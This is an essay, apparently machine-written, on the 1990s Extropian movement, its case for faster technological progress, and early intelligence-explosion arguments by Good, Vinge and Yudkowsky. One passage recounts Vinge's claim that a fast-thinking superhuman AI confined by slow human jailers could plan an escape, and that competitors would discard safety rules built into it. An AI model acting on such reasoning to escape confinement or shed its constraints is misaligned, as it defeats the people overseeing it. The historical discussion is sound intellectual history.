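# 1990s Technological Accelerationism and the Origins of Concern about AI Risk

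## Who the 1990s futurists were

The Extropians were a small, mostly American circle of futurists who argued, from 1988 onward, that technology could end ageing, death and scarcity and let people settle space, and that it should do so as soon as possible. They were transhumanists, meaning they believed people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Most were also libertarians who thought government slowed progress. Several people who later warned that an artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, spent part of the 1990s arguing on the group's mailing list.

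### A magazine, an institute and a mailing list

Max More and Tom W. Bell started the group. More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. While studying at Oxford in the 1980s, he became the first person in Europe to arrange for the American firm Alcor to freeze him at death, according to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Bell, another graduate student, who also wrote under the name T.O. Morrow. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes More as saying that he chose his new surname as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static".

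Bell coined the group's central word, "extropy". In January 1988 he was reading about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and wanted a term for the opposite movement, toward more information. "Negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning, so he replaced the "en" in "entropy" with "ex". He later told the list this story in *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, posting as T0Morrow (1997). *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) gives a broader definition that includes a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, diversity, opportunity and capacity for growth. Nobody could measure extropy or tried to, and the word served as a symbol for the group.

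The magazine *Extropy* came first. More recalled in *Re-crafting the extropian image* (2001) that he and Bell photocopied 50 copies of the first issue in the late summer of 1988 and gave them to whoever would take one. Sixteen more issues followed, the last in 1996. Judging by the contents listed in Reboil's *Extropy*, the early issues resembled a student philosophy magazine, with pieces on monogamy, psychedelics and what is wrong with death. Later issues had better-known contributors and harder subjects. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about minds in cyberspace, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle about copying a brain into a computer, Hal Finney about electronic cash, and Nick Szabo about contracts that software would enforce. The editors could not afford to pay any of them. More contrasted this with *Wired*, whose launch he had seen advertised on the sides of Los Angeles buses.

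Accounts differ on when the Extropy Institute, the nonprofit behind the magazine, began. The board's closing letter, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), gives 1990. Bostrom gives 1992, as does the sociologist James Hughes in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). The magazine's contents support the later date, at least for the public launch, because More announced the Institute in issue 9, two issues after the one that Hughes dates to 1991. In 1995 the Institute's headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and he admitted to McClellan that it was barely getting by financially. The board closed the Institute in 2006 and called its mission "essentially completed". A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, also mentioned how little money it had.

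Most of the arguing took place on the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. According to Hughes, most people who considered themselves Extropians never met another one in person and knew the movement only through e-mail. Bostrom, who took part, wrote that the quality of the messages varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of anything in print about the consequences of future technology. The list's archive is the main reason anyone can now check what participants believed at the time, rather than what they later remembered believing.

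Five conferences, all called Extro, took place in California between 1994 and 2001 and drew people with established reputations. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists the keynote speakers as Moravec, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 1997 a panel discussed whether AI would arrive gradually or all at once. The first session whose title concerned making a superhuman AI safe was "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" in 2001, with Yudkowsky among the speakers.

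### How many they were, and who

The group was tiny. In March 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. A 1994 *Wired* article by the science writer Ed Regis had by then made the Extropians much more visible, and their audience was always larger than their membership. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997. That figure is hard to reconcile with the membership count unless most readers never joined, which is plausible because subscribing took less commitment than joining.

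McClellan described the members as computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. One worked at Apple on the Newton, an early handheld computer. Another built props for science-fiction films and, like many others, had come to the movement through an interest in cryonics. McClellan's article plays up the movement's comic side, such as the Extropian handshake, and draws on a handful of Californians, but later figures are consistent with his description. Hughes reports that in an early 2002 poll of list participants, more than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. Some women had left the list because they found its style of argument adolescent and hyper-masculine.

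In the same poll, 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist. Members disagreed about whether these politics were part of extropianism or just common among extropians. In October 1997 Bostrom suggested on the list that extropianism was transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state. More called this misleading because the Extropian Principles, his statement of the group's values, had never made libertarianism a defining idea. Bostrom apologised for the mistake in the thread *History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (Bostrom, 1997). The mistake was understandable, since the magazine had published "Our Enemy, 'The State'" and an article on privately produced law, and More himself told McClellan that private owners would take better care of the oceans and the air.

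A few of the regulars matter for what came later. Robin Hanson, whom McClellan ranked first among the group's thinkers, wrote for the magazine about "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed claims, and about how the economy would change if copied human minds could work for wages. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. When Yudkowsky asked how to found an institute, Sandberg (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, told him that the Swedish transhumanists had started with their own mailing list and became a formal association in 1996. Natasha Vita-More, who still went by Nancie Clark in 1995, was an artist and More's partner. She later married him and became the Institute's president.

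Bostrom was a young Swedish philosopher living in England. In early 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they meant to be open to every political view and more respectable to academics than the Extropians were. Yudkowsky was younger, and was in his teens when he joined the discussions on the list. He wrote in *Transhumanist Kids* (1998) that at the age of 10 or 11 he had read Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a humorous tour of cryonicists and backyard rocket builders. By 2000 Goertzel was describing him as one of the more interesting young Extropians, who was designing a "seed AI", a program that would start out modestly intelligent and rewrite its own code to become smarter.

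### What they expected

The Extropians pinned their hopes on four technologies. None of them worked yet, and only cryonics was for sale.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build objects atom by atom. Coal and diamond are both carbon and differ only in how the atoms are arranged, so a machine that could position each atom could turn coal into diamond. By the same reasoning, it could remove a tumour from healthy tissue, build a spacecraft at almost no cost, or produce weapons in vast numbers. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley held that such machines were impossible unless they were biological. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he conceded that very little of the billions then being spent on "nanotechnology" went to the kind Drexler had proposed.

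Cryonics is the practice of freezing people who have just died. Robert Ettinger made the case for it in a 1962 book. Chemical activity nearly stops at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a frozen body barely decays. Medicine has generally improved with time, so future medicine might be able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. The practical problems were that ice crystals destroy cells, and that two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

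Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. In Bostrom's account, researchers would first scan a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it through powerful microscopes. They would then work out from the scan how the neurons connect, and combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they would run the whole structure on a very fast computer. If this succeeded, the result would have the original person's memories and personality, and it could live in a robot body or a simulated world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether it would be the original person.

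The fourth was superhuman AI, or superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name, the Singularity, in a 1993 essay.

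These hopes supported one another. Tiny machines might repair people frozen after death, and might also take a brain apart for scanning, while a superintelligence might design the machines. Anyone who had signed a cryonics contract therefore had a personal stake in the other technologies. But the Extropians disagreed about which mattered most, and the majority did not think it was AI. In a list of the Institute's aims written for prospective members, More put life extension first and artificial intelligence last, just after space settlement. The 1999 conference was about biotechnology. Yudkowsky stood out because he thought this order was backwards. He argued that people should build a smarter mind first because it would solve the other problems for them.

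### The word "accelerationism"

Nobody in the 1990s called the Extropians accelerationists. The word in its current sense comes from the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys, who used it to criticize quite different people. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, traces the name to his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), but a bibliography on Monoskop, a reference site for art and theory, lists a blog post by Noys titled "Accelerationism" from October 2008.

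His subject was a strand of European philosophy whose adherents wanted to escape capitalism by speeding it up until it gave way to something else. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, still defines the movement by its goal of a "postcapitalist future". The Extropians, by contrast, liked capitalism and wanted much more of it. The word has also come to describe far-right extremists who hope that violence will bring on social collapse, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement from 2022 that favours building AI as fast as possible. E/acc has made the label seem natural for the 1990s group too, because both are enthusiastic about technology, markets and the spread of mind through the universe.

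"Accelerationism" is a later label for the Extropians' view that technological progress should go faster. The label fits well enough, since More's short definition of transhumanism, which Goertzel quotes, includes the "continuation and acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life. But it doesn't imply that the Extropians drew on the philosophers Noys had in mind.

### Chronology, 1988–2008

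- 1988: Bell coins "extropy"; first issue of *Extropy*
- 1990: More publishes his definition of transhumanism
- 1991: the Extropians mailing list opens
- 1992: probable public launch of the Extropy Institute
- 1993: Vinge's essay on the Singularity
- 1994: first Extro conference; Regis's article in *Wired*
- 1995: second Extro conference; McClellan's article in *The Observer*
- 1996: last printed issue of *Extropy*
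- 1997: third Extro conference, with a panel on the arrival of AI
- 1998: Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association
- 1999: fourth Extro conference, on biotechnology
- 2000: the computer scientist Bill Joy calls for limits on dangerous research; founding of the Singularity Institute, to build a seed AI
- 2001: fifth and last Extro conference; Yudkowsky writes on "Friendly AI"
- 2002: Bostrom's paper on existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential
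- 2003: Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste"
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford
- 2006: the Extropy Institute closes
- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk appears in print; Noys's blog post "Accelerationism"

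## The case for faster technological progress

Most of the Extropians' reasons for wanting technology to move faster were older than the group. Nobody on the list set them out as a formal argument, but five claims recur in More's writing and in the books he told members to read:

1. Technological progress has made human life much better.
2. People can overcome the supposed limits to economic growth.
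3. Delay costs lives, because people die waiting for inventions that could have reached them sooner.
4. Space offers nearly unlimited energy and materials.
5. Central control slows discovery, because no committee knows enough to pick the right ideas in advance.

Anyone who accepts all five will think that slowing technology down needs a very good excuse.

### Pournelle's reply to the prophets of scarcity

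The tone of the argument came from a 1970s quarrel. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the next two decades. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen and scientists, sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of population, industry and resources. The study projected that existing trends would take humanity beyond the Earth's capacity within 100 years. Meadows, Meadows and Randers (1992) repeated the warning in *Beyond the Limits* and thought the outlook had got worse.

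The science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered both in his columns for the magazine *Galaxy*, collected in *A Step Farther Out* (1979). The publisher Baen still introduces the columns by quoting Ehrlich's prediction. Pournelle's slogan was "survival with style", meaning prosperity for poor countries as well as rich ones. In 1978 he described the alternative, in which taxes, impact statements, lawsuits and hearings smother new technology with "delays, delays, delays" (quoted in a Fourmilab review, 2012).

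He accepted that a single planet has limits. If Earth were the only source of energy and materials, he wrote in a chapter Baen has put online, he would probably be "crying Doom" himself. He had written in favour of conservation since 1957. He objected to zero growth because it would condemn most of the world to permanent poverty when there was plenty of energy and ore beyond Earth.

More put the book on the Extropians' reading list. Yudkowsky had already read it, at the age of nine. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that it taught him to see history as one long fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, lawmakers would have banned the car to protect the saddle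 industry. One reader replied that something close to this had happened, since early traffic laws had made cars almost useless in some places.

This version of history is selective. Yudkowsky remembered Pournelle's opponents as predicting famine within years, which fits Ehrlich, whose famines never came on the scale he predicted, but not *The Limits to Growth*, which was mostly about the 21st century and which nobody could have refuted by 1990. The list of foolish fears also includes only fears that turned out to be foolish. Another reader, Brian Jaress, made the more basic point that technology as a whole can have improved the average life without every particular technology being good. The first of the five claims is about technology as a whole, so it does not settle whether to build a particular one.

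### Room to grow

Pournelle's optimism depended on getting off the planet, which seemed practical in the 1970s. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed large settlements in open space in *Physics Today* in 1974, and a year later he argued in *Science* that they could supply the Earth with energy. According to the online magazine The Space Review, a *National Geographic* feature from the period followed a reporter of the future on a tour of such a colony. The captions described mining the Moon as "sandbox simple", and a footnote announced that NASA would publish its own design study within a month.

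The plans for space colonies were detailed. In the National Space Society's *Toward Distant Suns*, about 100 miners on the Moon would pack soil into forty-pound bags and fire them into space with an electromagnetic catapult. A large cone would catch 100,000 tons of soil a month, or about two bags every second. Two thousand workers in a "construction shack" would turn the soil into a colony.

An essay filed under the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1979) argued for building in open space because sunlight there is constant and structures need no support. Only matter is scarce, and the essay argued that settlers should get it from the asteroids because lifting it out of a planet's gravity is expensive.

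None of these colonies exists, but the resources they would use do. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. That amount is still finite, and if energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years. The resources of space are therefore not "boundless", but they would postpone the limit long enough for Pournelle's purposes.

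### More's principles, and how they changed

"Boundless" was More's word. The Extropian Principles had five headings in their best-known form: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Their initials spell BEST DO IT SO. He revised the text for more than a decade. The Lifeboat Foundation has reposted the version of August 1992. The version of January 1996, which he sent to the list that July as *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), states the five claims most fully. He replaced it with *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), and in 2003 it became *The Principles of Extropy*, which the Lifeboat Foundation also reproduces. The one-paragraph summary of the first principle changed as follows:

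| Version | Name | Lifespan sought | How far growth should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Boundless Expansion | "unlimited" | "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence" |
| 1996 | Boundless Expansion | "unlimited" | "Expanding into the universe and advancing without end" |
| 1998 | Perpetual Progress | "indefinite" | Same words as in 1996 |
| 2003 | Perpetual Progress | "open-ended" | "Growing in healthy directions without bound" |

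By 2003 the summary no longer mentioned the universe, and the word "healthy" had been added. By 1996 More had also replaced the 1992 text's "personal power" with "effectiveness". Some members saw the 1998 revision as political correctness, and one wrote in the thread *v2.5 vs v3.0* that the old principles "have enough GRIT". More denied that political correctness was the reason. He explained in October 2000 that "Boundless Expansion" had made many people think of growth for its own sake and of paving over the universe, when he had meant improvement.

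The argument about resources hardly changed. In 1996 More wrote that resource limits "are not immutable", and he listed the economist Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* among the ten books to read first. Simon argued that when a material runs short its price rises, which rewards anyone who uses less of it, finds more of it or invents a substitute. More concluded that the price system removes "any need for a brake on growth and progress". This goes further than Pournelle, who thought that without space the pessimists would probably be right. Simon's argument works only for things that have a price, so More wanted private owners for the air and the oceans.

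The principle of Self-Transformation changed more in tone than in aim. In every version, people should use reason, responsibility and experiment to improve themselves morally, intellectually and physically. In 1996 More added a defence of the right to take risks with one's own body. He wrote that Extropians "vigorously resist" anyone who uses the state to impose judgments about the "safety and effectiveness" of self-experiments. "Safety and effectiveness" is nearly the legal standard for drugs in the United States. The 1996 discussion also named uploading and "biostasis", the preservation of the dead, as ways to beat death. In 1998 More left both out of this passage, added emotional refinement and better relationships, and gave individual choice its own principle, Self-Direction. He had earlier considered folding Self-Transformation into a principle called "Limitless Improvement", but it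 kept its name and stayed second in the list.

Max More's politics softened more than his other views. In 1996 he listed democracy, tribalism and feudalism among the things people were "evolving away from" on the way to a society coordinated by markets. In 1998 his principle of Spontaneous Order became Open Society, and he said that Extropians could pursue their goals under many kinds of free institution. He still argued, like the economist Friedrich Hayek, that prices combine more knowledge than any group of experts can collect, and that many people trying different things at once will discover more than a central planner who tries one. He called this "social parallel processing".

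Both versions contain a sentence in favour of "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so he had some concern about danger. But running experiments in parallel is a good way to learn only if the others can continue when one fails.

### The deaths nobody sees

Drug approval was the libertarians' favourite example of caution causing deaths. Since 1962, American companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe. When an official approves a harmful drug, newspapers report on the victims, but when an official delays a good one, people die of the disease they already had and their families never learn that a treatment existed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too much. Max More later included the neglected harms of caution in his Proactionary Principle, and Bostrom applied similar reasoning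 to delays in settling space.

Robin Hanson had written about slow drug approvals, and a reader responded by citing thalidomide, a sedative that caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky replied that the FDA's slowness prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000.

Those figures almost certainly come from Gieringer (1985), *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, an article in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. They are ten times too high, because Gieringer estimated 5,000 casualties against 21,000 to 120,000 lives *per decade*, and either Yudkowsky or the page he linked to gave these as yearly figures. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' views on the FDA, correctly gives the figures per decade and adds that the 5,000 are "not lives", since most of them are injuries.

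Gieringer estimated that, between 1950 and 1977, new drugs lowered the combined death rate from eleven diseases by 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. For about 200 million Americans over 27 years, this means that each year's new drugs lowered the annual death toll by a further 3,700 to 7,600. Delaying every drug by a year would have added that many deaths each year, or 37,000 to 76,000 over a decade. Scaling this result to the reported approval times for important drugs, which were 8 to 19 months, gives his range. The low end also leaves out tuberculosis, because the main drugs against it came before 1950.

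To estimate the harm that FDA regulation might have prevented, Gieringer looked at drug disasters in other countries. Three drugs caused most of the harm: thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and a diarrhoea medicine that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. If such disasters had been as frequent in the United States as in other developed countries, it would have had roughly one more the size of thalidomide every two or three decades. Of the three drugs, the FDA had stopped only thalidomide, and Gieringer thought this was partly luck, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the danger.

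With the period corrected, Gieringer's figures become about 500 casualties prevented by the FDA and 2,100 to 12,000 lives lost to its delays each year. The ratio is still between 4 and 24 to one, but it rests on guesswork, as Gieringer said. He estimated the drugs' benefits from mortality tables and conversations with doctors. He assumed that a delay in approval postpones every later benefit by the same amount, although drugs for high blood pressure had gone underused for more than a decade after approval. Most of the drugs he counted had come onto the market before 1962, when delays were short, so the total is better read as an estimate of the deaths that longer delays would cause than as a count of people who died.

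His best example was timolol, a heart drug. The FDA took seven months to approve it for preventing second heart attacks, after a study had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. That delay led to roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths, though doctors could legally have prescribed a similar drug in the meantime.

Later work mostly supports him on drugs. In 1992, Congress began charging companies fees to speed up reviews. The economists Tomas Philipson and Ernst Berndt, cited in *Quotations*, found no significant change afterwards in how many drugs were withdrawn from the market. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that the fee laws gained consumers between $5 billion and $19 billion. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) described a harm that earlier studies had missed, which is that patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unapproved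 ones that may be unsafe. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed to an overlooked benefit of regulation: it deters people from trying to sell quack remedies that would never be approved. Gieringer's comparison with other countries can't measure this benefit, since those countries had regulators too.

### When a technology can fail only once

Even if Gieringer was exactly right about drugs, his method can't be applied to a technology that might kill everyone. Pournelle gave a version of this warning in *A Step Farther Out*, where he often told readers that the rules change in space, because someone who seals a pressure suit carelessly even once dies. Yudkowsky admitted that he had read the warning as a boy and ignored it, because in novels only minor characters died that way.

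Averages are useful when losses are limited and people can learn from those losses. The FDA's critics themselves rely on this condition. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* classes the approval of a bad drug as a "self-correcting" error, since the victims are visible and the drug comes off the market, but says that the rejection of a good drug does not correct itself. The opposite is true of a technology that could cause extinction, because the next government could reverse a mistaken delay but nobody would be left to correct a mistaken approval.

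The historical record also could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to read it. If each of 100 inventions had a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37%. The survivors would see the same record of 100 successes as if the risk had been zero. As another of Yudkowsky's readers objected, past accidents were also limited because past technology was weak. A bad steam engine in 1800 might have killed a few dozen people.

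The people who die waiting still count, though, and their deaths can be roughly weighed against the danger of moving faster. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If a technology would end all of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would justify at most about a 0.75% extra risk of killing everyone, counting only people now alive. For a technology that saved 12,000 lives a year, the top of Gieringer's corrected range, the limit would be about one in 700,000. So the case for haste depends on how large the danger is, which can't be determined from the history of medicine.

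A separate problem is that some technologies endanger people who haven't consented to the risk. More's principle protects people who take risks with their own bodies. Gieringer wanted patients to choose for themselves after reading a warning, but he thought antibiotics might be an exception, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. A technology that endangers everyone is an extreme case of that exception.

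### Hanson's objection from inside the group

Hanson also questioned whether settling space would bring the plenty that the Extropians expected. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) he modelled settlers who move outward through the stars between "oases", places with usable resources. At each stop they decide how long to stay and build, how many "seeds" to send onward and how fast to send them.

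Nothing travels faster than light, so people at the centre of the settled region cannot direct what happens at its edge. Whatever the first settlers wanted, after enough steps of settlement the frontier will be populated by the descendants of those whose choices put the most successors there. This natural selection allowed Hanson to predict how settlers would behave while assuming very little about their technology or values.

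The race for the frontier may waste much of what makes it worth reaching. If an unclaimed oasis goes to whoever arrives first, a group that stops to build something worthwhile loses the next one to a group that hurried. So every group has a reason to spend more on speed, just as fishermen in open waters have a reason to catch the fish before others do. They would all have more if they all slowed down, but no group gains by slowing down alone. Hanson also thought that such a wave could leave behind large quiet regions with vast unused resources, which would help explain why the sky looks empty.

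More's remedy for pollution, private ownership, would also work here in principle, because settlers who could own a star before they reached it would have no need to race. But someone would have to enforce their claims over distances that light takes years or centuries to cross, against rivals whom selection had favoured for ignoring such claims. An authority able to do that would look a lot like the central control that More's principles opposed. Even a wasteful race might leave humanity's descendants with far more than the Earth could give them, but the settlers who ended up with it would be the ones best at racing, and they might not want any of the things the Extropians had hoped to find in space.

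## How progress was expected to speed itself up

Pournelle and More wrote about inventions that people would make at a human pace. Yudkowsky planned to build a smarter mind first, and his plan depended on the older idea that once machines do the inventing, each improvement should bring the next one sooner.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good stated the idea in 1965, and *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes him at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided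 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

If Good was right, improvement could continue past the human level. But he left open how long each new machine would take to design and how much better it would be, and an "explosion" depends on both. His definition also required the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which matters because a machine that beat people at nearly all research but failed at one necessary step would have to wait for people to do that step, however fast it did the rest.

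### Vinge's dates and warnings

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and smarter than people
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

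The first three depend on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected that trend to lead to superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He expected progress to speed up by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations much faster would outpace people in the same way, and it could use its lead to create still more intelligent minds. The comparison supports a large jump better than it supports runaway progress, because human thought sped up invention enormously without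 improving human brains.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might do far more than generally assumed, so computers could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. He returned to this possibility in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he supposed that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold increase in power adds the same fixed amount.

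Vinge was far from sure that people would survive the Singularity. He called human extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. He thought governments could not prevent the Singularity even if they were terrified of it, because automation brings such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. Vinge responded by asking readers to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. In one week of the jailers' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape. He also distrusted rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them.

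Vinge had hoped that making people smarter would be safer than building AI. He concluded that it was probably easier but not clearly safer, because millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human minds, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### The calculation of 1996

Yudkowsky took the same event as a reason to hurry. His post to the mailing list on 18 November 1996, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), announced a new web page, *Staring into the Singularity*, with its "Interim Meaning Of Life: 'Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!'" That advice also depended on the outcome being good, and he believed at the time that the Powers, Vinge's fictional name for superintelligent beings, would be ethical.

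The list had already seen the central calculation. Computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling after machines reach human equivalence therefore takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year, the next take six months, and so on:

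2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Computer power, he wrote, "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each doubling instead needs *r* times as much work as the one before, the *n*th takes 2*r*ⁿ⁻¹ years of work. Researchers running 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as fast finish it in 2(*r*/2)ⁿ⁻¹ calendar years. For *r* below 2, these intervals shrink and add up to 2/(1 − *r*/2) years. At *r* = 2, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years.

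| Work per doubling, relative to the last (*r*) | First four doublings, in years | Time until computers are 1,000 times faster | Time to "infinity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 67 years | never |

The third column matters more than the last because no real computer becomes infinitely fast. The third column also shows that nothing dramatic happens exactly at *r* = 2. A world with *r* = 1.9 would look much like one with ordinary progress for a decade or more.

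Chipmaking gives a rough idea of the real value of *r*. According to OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That works out to 12 to 16% more researchers for each of the 20 to 25 doublings since then, or an *r* of about 1.15. At that value, Yudkowsky's four years would become a little under five, which is too small a change to refute his argument.

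But this probably makes the calculation look better than it is, because chip engineers also had better computers each time. If those computers made them more productive, each doubling took more effective work than the headcount suggests. Yudkowsky returned to this question in 2008, during a long debate with Hanson, when he asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall to around its 1998 level, so better computers had helped human engineers much less than proportionally. If that is right, *r* stays well below 2.

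The calculation also assumes that all of the work speeds up, even building factories and waiting for test results, which is harder to defend. If every doubling also took three months of factory time that no amount of thinking could shorten, the intervals would shrink toward three months. Computers would be 1,000 times faster after about six and a half years. That is still very fast, but the growth would be steady, with no singularity in the mathematical sense.

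Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, objected to the first line on the same day. He wrote that computer power was not doubling smoothly. Memory speeds were hardly rising, and chipmakers would reach the limits of printing circuits with light and then have to wait for nanotechnology. He thought hardware had already entered "the saturation zone", much too early. He also estimated that a workstation of the time was equivalent to about 100 neurons, and pointed out that a mathematical singularity differs from Vinge's.

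A later version of the page opened by saying that the numbers meet in 2021, and Yudkowsky added that he would "like to do it sooner". Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted this opening alongside an old joke about Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had grown so fast since the singer's death that they would make up a third of humanity by 2019. Yudkowsky had moved away from the curves by then. In a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, he complained that people now used "Singularity" for graphs of processing power, which was not what the word had historically meant.

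### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

Other futurists reached similar dates without assuming that AI would improve itself. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how much computation a brain performs, then extended the century's trend in computer costs to predict when hardware that powerful would be cheap enough. His method did not depend on machines speeding up their own development, since human engineers could do all of the work.

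Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the exponential growth of computing was itself speeding up, based on data from 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to replace chips, as chips had replaced transistors and transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He also wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

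Kurzweil's model included feedback, but it operated through society as a whole. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, he assumed that knowledge makes computers faster, that faster computers add to knowledge, and that spending on computers grows exponentially as well. Knowledge then follows a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve eventually becomes enormous but is finite at every date, and Kurzweil said that his growth rates never become infinite. Yudkowsky's curve reaches infinity because the growth rate of the researchers' speed depends on that speed.

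The two arguments also need different evidence. Kurzweil's argument could be tested against computer prices and did not depend on machines ever doing research. Good's did, so nobody could test it in the 1990s, when no machine was doing research. Yudkowsky drew on both arguments in his 1996 calculation. He took a trend that human engineers had produced and applied it to machines doing the engineers' work, without evidence that the trend would continue. He later treated "accelerating change" and the "intelligence explosion" as separate schools of thought on his website, where he also called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

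### More and Hanson against the jump

In 1998 about a dozen futurists commented on Vinge's essay in an online colloquium. Most were sympathetic to his idea and several were regulars on the Extropians list, so their doubts are more interesting than an outsider's.

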